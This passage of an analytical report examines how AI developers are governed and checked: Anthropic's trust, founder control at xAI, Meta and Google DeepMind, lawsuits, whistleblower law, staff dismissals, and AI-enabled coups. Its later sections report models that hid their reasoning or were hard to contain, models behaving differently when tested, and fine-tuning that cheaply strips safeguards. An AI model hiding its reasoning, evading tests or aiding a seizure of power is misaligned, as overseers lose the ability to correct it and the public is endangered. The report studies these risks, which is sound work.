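The override can also be reasonably defended, because a group that chooses its own members can become careless or extreme, and someone has to be able to replace it. Ben & Jerry's and its owner spent years in conflict partly because nobody could. But it is hard to find someone suitable to hold that power, since investors want returns, founders may want control, and employees have stock and careers at stake. Requiring two of these groups to agree is safer than trusting one, but at Anthropic one of the two groups employs the other, and they work together every day.

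Critics who worry about investors, such as Fried and Reiter, should prefer the old arrangement to the new one. If stockholders now need the founders' help to end the trust, the failsafe works only when both groups agree. Before the filing, a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) criticized the trust for being opaque and not disclosing its rules. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, which addressed much of that criticism. The trustees' advice to the company is still mostly private, so outsiders can't see how the trustees apply the rules.

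The balance will shift again as the founders leave. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will be the strongest force in the company once their share lapses. The board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, so no single election can replace all the directors. Many companies once used this arrangement to resist takeovers, but most large American ones have since abandoned it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. A company that wants its mission to outlast its founders may see that as an advantage, though the arrangement would also keep a complacent board in place for longer.

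### What the record of founder-controlled companies shows

Unequal voting rights have become common. Lichtenberg summarises data on American public offerings since 1980 compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41% of newly listed companies had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among newly listed technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

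Technology companies that listed with two or more classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the fear that founders who can't be fired will ruin their companies. But it doesn't show that founder control causes success, because founders can demand extra votes only when investors are very keen to buy. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste followed companies for longer in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) and found that dual-class companies' early advantage in valuation faded within roughly six to nine years.

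Neither result measures whether a company kept to a public mission. In Ritter's data, a company would count as a success if its founder released a dangerous model early and made shareholders rich, and it might count as a failure if its founder held the model back for the public's sake.

### xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

The other large American developers have no mission body, so any restraint beyond what the law and the market impose must come from the person or parent company that controls them.

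| Developer | Who can stop a release that its leader wants | What depends on character |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A board majority that the trust elects | Whether trustees and directors act, and whether founders and staff accept the result |
| xAI | SpaceX's board, whose members Elon Musk can replace | Whether Musk will listen to objections, and whether he keeps to the mission at all |
| Meta | Meta's board, whose members Mark Zuckerberg can replace | Whether Zuckerberg will give up revenue or reach for safety |
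| Google DeepMind | Google's management and Alphabet's board | Whether the parent will accept costly caution, and whether Demis Hassabis will ask for it |

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024, around the time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. The public learned of the change more than a year late, and scholars and even lawyers went on describing xAI as a public benefit corporation after it had dropped the status. The change shows how easily a mission can lose its legal form when no independent body has to agree, whereas OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general to restructure. Dropping the status may have made little practical difference, because only shareholders could have enforced the purpose in court, and it doesn't prove that Musk had stopped caring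 about xAI's mission.

Musk controlled both companies when xAI became part of SpaceX. Texas law normally requires two thirds of the votes for a fundamental change such as a merger, and he holds more than that, so he can approve one alone. In 2017, Musk told OpenAI's other founders that he didn't want sole control of AGI. If xAI built AGI, he would come closer to sole control of it than anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic would, and his own restraint would be the main safeguard.

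Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025. If he opposed a proposal to test models for longer, it would fail with about 39% of the vote even if every other shareholder supported it. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent group that the company funds, reviews decisions about users' posts and has no power over AI models. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk it couldn't reduce, and Zuckerberg wrote that July that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Investors could not remove him for keeping those promises at great expense, or stop him from dropping them.

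Shareholders can't dismiss Zuckerberg or Musk, so the two men's decisions about safety are better evidence of what they want than the same decisions would be from someone whose job was at risk. They may still want a higher price for their own stock.

Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is in the opposite position. He and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, reportedly on condition that Google set up an ethics board and keep the technology out of military use. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years seeking more independence. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year without agreeing. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on Google for money and computers, and Google had recently written off £1.1 billion that the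 laboratory owed it. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and put Hassabis in charge of both.

Hassabis therefore can't use the laboratory for his own purposes as easily as a founder with a majority of the votes could. Google could stop him from rushing out a model to be first, but it could also overrule him if he wanted to hold one back. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had just over half of its votes in 2025, so together they can make the final decision if they choose to. They don't run the company from day to day, and neither has made a binding promise about DeepMind's mission.

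In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis and another executive signed the post explaining the new principles. The post argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share their values should work together. Hassabis may have changed his mind since 2014, as many people in the industry did. If he hadn't, he had no vote, trust or contract strong enough to keep the pledge in place, so he could only have stayed or resigned.

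## Courts, regulators and staff as outside checks

Outsiders couldn't easily have enforced Google's weapons pledge in court because it was only a public statement. A mission in a certificate of incorporation has more legal force, but few people have standing (the right to sue) to enforce it. Employees can put pressure on a company without standing, and they have sometimes changed what an AI company did when no court could.

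### Who can enforce a mission in court

| Who can act | Against whom | What they would have to show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state attorney general | OpenAI's nonprofit, and its for-profit company through the 2025 agreements | Directors misused charitable assets, neglected their duties or broke the agreements | Small charity offices that rarely see inside a company |
| Shareholders with enough stock | OpenAI and Anthropic, as PBCs | Directors were uninformed or conflicted, or made a choice no sensible person would approve | Most shareholders profit from the decisions in question |
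| California's attorney general, under the state's 2025 AI safety law | Any large developer of the most advanced models | The company broke its own published safety framework or misled people about it | Low fines, and the company can rewrite the framework |
| Members of the public | Any developer | The company harmed them personally | A mission gives them no right to sue |

An attorney general who sues a charity's directors has to show more than a bad decision, because courts generally defer to honest, informed judgements. A director could defend almost any product launch as a way of benefiting humanity. It would be easier to prove that OpenAI had broken a specific term of its agreement with California, such as the duty to give notice before changing its mission. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, so attorneys general often negotiate instead, as California and Delaware did over OpenAI's restructuring.

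State attorneys general also act when they can point to particular victims. In June 2026, 42 of them were investigating OpenAI, and New York demanded records on advertising, users' data and the treatment of children (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. The investigation could change how ChatGPT treats children without anyone deciding whether OpenAI has kept to its mission.

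Donors can sometimes sue a charity too. Musk sued OpenAI, but lost because he had waited too long. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, conclude that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's obligations. Few people could afford such a lawsuit, and a private plaintiff may also have ambitions of their own. Musk ran a competitor that stood to gain if he won.

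Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation's directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person would benefit from the mission or suffer from the company's conduct. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against the mission, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

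OpenAI isn't listed, so 2% would have cost about $17 billion at its April valuation. At Anthropic, a group of worried people could now qualify by jointly buying about 24,100 shares at the offer price, a far smaller stake than outside shareholders need to enforce the company's trust agreement. But the group would generally have to own the stock before the decision it wanted to challenge.

Winning a lawsuit would be much harder than qualifying to bring one. Directors meet their legal duty if they knew the relevant facts, had no conflict of interest apart from owning the company's stock, and made a choice that some sensible person could approve. Even directors who got the balance wrong would seldom have to pay damages, because the law doesn't treat that failure as bad faith or disloyalty unless they had a conflict or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

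Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013, but its Court of Chancery didn't rule on their directors' duties until July 29, 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A private company needed cash and borrowed from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their ownership from about 25% to nearly 85% if they converted the debt into stock. Other shareholders sued the committee that negotiated the deal, arguing mainly that it hadn't looked hard enough for a better offer. The judge dismissed the claims, partly because the complaint was about the shareholders' money and didn't address the other interests the directors had to balance.

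The decision therefore gives boards a good deal of freedom, but it doesn't show how a court would treat shareholders who accused a company of abandoning its mission for profit. Such shareholders would do well to inspect the company's records before suing. According to the law firm Akerman, the judge repeatedly faulted the plaintiffs for not using their right to do so. Minutes showing that directors never discussed a model's dangers would help prove that they were uninformed.

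California's 2025 safety law, usually called SB 53, lets the state enforce some company promises that no shareholder could. It requires developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A company can also weaken its framework without penalty, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

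### What staff can do

Employees can constrain a leader by revealing information, refusing to do the work, or leaving. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to develop AI for weapons, a pledge it dropped in 2025. The staff succeeded without legal power because Google needed them and could easily do without the contract.

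Information often matters even when it doesn't change a decision. The public knows that OpenAI executives rejected warnings before the Hugging Face incident only because people told reporters. A resignation can also inform the public if the person explains it. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his letter was viewed more than 100 million times within days and led three senators with very different positions on AI to support the same bill.

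Other lawmakers called for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that New York's city council invited Coxon to testify in October alongside representatives of large AI companies. His effect on Anthropic is less clear. Amodei's first essay calling for a slowdown appeared around the same time, but there is no public evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted it.

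Leaving has drawbacks for the mission as well. The person who leaves can no longer warn colleagues or see what happens inside the company, and the company may replace them with someone less worried. Departing staff can also make competition worse. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over disagreements about safety, and the company they started is now one of OpenAI's closest rivals.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

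Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign. He said the equity at risk was about 85% of his family's net worth.

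Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. He could have signed them without noticing the provision. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

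Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included a ban on criticism in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged this in July 2024 and said that the company had stopped using such terms and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

Even without such a clause, staff who own shares may keep quiet, because they lose money if a warning lowers the price. Owning shares also gives them a reason to use their power against the mission. In 2023, while OpenAI's employees were waiting to sell shares, they threatened to leave unless the board, which was supposed to protect the mission, reversed a decision. An unlisted company has more power over its staff because it largely controls when they can sell. Anthropic's staff will depend less on the company for this once they can sell on the stock exchange, though they will still care about the price.

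### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the main technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine it. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had investigated and found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

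The three published their own account on October 8, in a letter to OpenAI's safety committee and two other groups. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking a story about Astra to The Information and say they stayed within their jobs when they spoke to outsiders. Each also described a different problem:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
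- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believes the company fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

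OpenAI said the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had still not disclosed its specific reasons. Later reports said OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research, another outside safety organisation. The three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, according to Constantin.

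The public evidence doesn't show who is right. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also out of habit or for privacy. A company that builds dangerous technology has good reasons to punish leaks, and outsiders don't know what the three shared. OpenAI could say more about which rules they broke without revealing what they shared. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, its silence leaves other employees unable to tell which conversations with outside evaluators might get them fired. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clear rules for such contacts, which would help the company enforce its policies and protect its staff.

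### Letters and anonymous warnings

Employees can reduce the risk of punishment by speaking as a group. On July 28, 2026, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development across the industry. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people signed the statement and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI.

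The statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don’t want a pause" but were concerned about where the technology was going (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed too. Their support made the statement more persuasive to governments but weaker evidence of conflict inside the companies, because staff took little risk in signing something their leaders had endorsed.

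By November some employees were more critical of their leaders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and some of these models had proved difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Researchers who knew the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

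An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a recent model whose training the company had delayed to improve security. The sources fear what executives might do, which isn't evidence that anyone has already made that choice. Two dozen anonymous people can't show how common the view is among thousands of employees. But they can see models that no regulator or customer has tested, so their warnings would be hard to get from anyone else.

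### Whistleblower law and its gaps

SB 53 also protects employees who report danger, but only those at developers of the most advanced models whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.

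A protected employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company punishes the employee, they must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director whom a report accuses.

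The protection still doesn't cover contractors, most engineers on product teams, or a safety researcher who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. If OpenAI did fire Korbak for the way he talked to METR, this part of SB 53 would probably not help him, unless he had also raised a qualifying danger with a manager or an official. The protection also doesn't cover someone who reports that leaders are lawfully neglecting the mission, or that a chief executive cares more about winning than about safety.

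Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees of any kind who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. Federal law protects people at listed companies, now including Anthropic's staff, who report fraud against shareholders. But both laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, and releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with supporters from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations, and it would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked Altman for a voluntary promise not to fire whistleblowers who shared safety information, which suggests that staff still had no federal law to rely on.

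### Evaluators inside companies and the power to stop training

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can see problems without relying on employees to risk their careers by reporting them. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman publicly promised on September 12, 2026, to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. Anthropic has made a similar commitment. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their own dismissal as a reason to limit METR's access.

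The value of this access depends on its terms. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish, or who can lose access after a critical report, has some of the same reasons to keep quiet as an employee. Evaluators also depend on staff to explain what they are looking at, and staff who have just seen OpenAI fire METR's main contact may be less open. A law could reduce both problems by guaranteeing access and protecting employees who answer evaluators' questions.

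Fan and Nguyen propose a different legal requirement, a safety committee on the board of every AI startup. It would change little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one. At a company like SpaceX, Musk could replace directors who disagreed with him, so the committee would need members he couldn't remove.

Evaluators can find a danger but can't make a company stop, so Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block risky training. Nolan reports that the US government has already restricted access to two Anthropic models for several weeks in 2026 under export controls, and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, with few rules or public explanations. But controls on release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the attack happened during an internal test and one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

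A power to block training would cover such models, but officials have ambitions too. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in 2026 shows how a government might use its authority to punish a company for disagreeing with it. Published criteria, a time limit on each order and a quick appeal to a court would make such punishment harder, and would also make it harder for a company to dismiss a justified order as political.

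### How capable AI could weaken these checks

Staff can constrain a leader who needs them, but that need may shrink as AI does more of the work. According to Nolan, Anthropic published research in June 2026 showing that Claude already wrote the large majority of new code in the company's codebase. If models could also run experiments and train their successors, a threat by 700 employees to leave would do less damage than it did at OpenAI in 2023. For a time, though, the few people who still understood the systems might gain influence because they would be harder to replace.

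Control of the company would also become more valuable. In the earlier example, Leader C valued the top job at $1 billion and stood to lose $150 million from a delay. If powerful AI made the job worth $20 billion to C, the same delay would cost C $3 billion.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider the extreme case, in which leaders use AI to seize power, in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that people who seized power in the past needed soldiers, officials and others to cooperate, and that AI able to replace these helpers would remove an important safeguard. They worry about heads of government as well as leaders of AI companies. A leader might openly deploy AI systems that obey only him, or have engineers hide a loyalty to him in systems that the government later buys for its army. A small group might also keep the best AI to itself and use it for planning, persuasion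 or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

The more people a leader's illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse and expose it. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 92%. If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only five people, the chance falls to 23%.

One objection to this scenario is that armies and governments adopt new technology slowly, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology*. A leader couldn't replace soldiers with AI until someone had built and bought the machines. Another objection is that several companies have similar models, so one that misused its AI might face opponents with AI almost as good. This protection would weaken if one company used AI to speed up its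 own research and moved far ahead.

Another objection is that the leader might not be able to control the AI. The employees who spoke to Mills described models that were hard to contain and sometimes hid their reasoning. A leader can't safely use a model to seize power if it might not obey, although an ambitious leader might try. The remedies also have drawbacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want more than one group to have access to the most powerful abilities, but wider access gives criminals more chances to steal or misuse them.

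The analysis is about what AI could make possible, and it isn't evidence that any current leader has such a plan. But insiders raised the concern in 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever objected to Musk's terms because they feared that one person could end up controlling AGI.

### Models that refuse to help

If AI takes over the work of people who might have refused to help with an abuse of power, developers could train it to refuse as well. Anthropic attempts this with the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants Claude to think and behave and which it uses in training. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them even if Anthropic requests it. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts,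 elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. One of the few things Claude must never do is help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

OpenAI made related promises in a 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. For example, it promised never to allow its models to facilitate mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life.

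A model that refuses to take part in wrongdoing has less power than an employee who refuses, because the employee can also resign or tell the authorities. A model can't leave, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic reasonably argues that a model could be mistaken or tricked with false evidence. A leader could also divide a plan into harmless-looking tasks, and a model may see only its own part, while an employee might hear about the rest from a colleague.

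Using many copies of a model doesn't solve this, because they will often make the same choice. In the calculation above, if the 45 people were replaced with copies of one model that had a 5% chance of refusing and exposing the plan, the chance of exposure would rise only from 23% to about 26%. A model that refused 95% of the time would be a much stronger safeguard than any single employee, but all its copies might fail together.

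The greatest difficulty is that Anthropic writes the rule and can change it. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to resist correction or retraining through the company's legitimate processes, even if Claude disagrees, because training might give a model bad values without anyone noticing and engineers would then need to be able to fix them. But the same ability to retrain Claude would let a future leader remove its refusal to help that leader.

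Removing a model's refusals can be cheap. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) got past many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to change, but their developers have far more control over them than a customer does. Anthropic also acknowledges that the constitution covers its main public models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A leader planning something illegitimate would have a strong reason to use a model without the rule.

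The rule is still an obstacle, because someone has to train the model that lacks it. As long as people do the training, a leader must find willing engineers, and engineers may refuse or leave evidence. Once models can do the training, the protection depends on whether Claude would refuse to build a successor without the rule, and Anthropic could retrain Claude before asking.

Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or using Claude in harmful ways, and that it wants to make these easier for outsiders to trust. It could give evaluators access to every powerful model its staff use and let them check how it trained each one. Evaluators would need to check the training as well as test the models, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Anthropic could also require the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any change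 to the rule about seizing power. The founders and employees could still overrule the trust together, but they would need to persuade many people.
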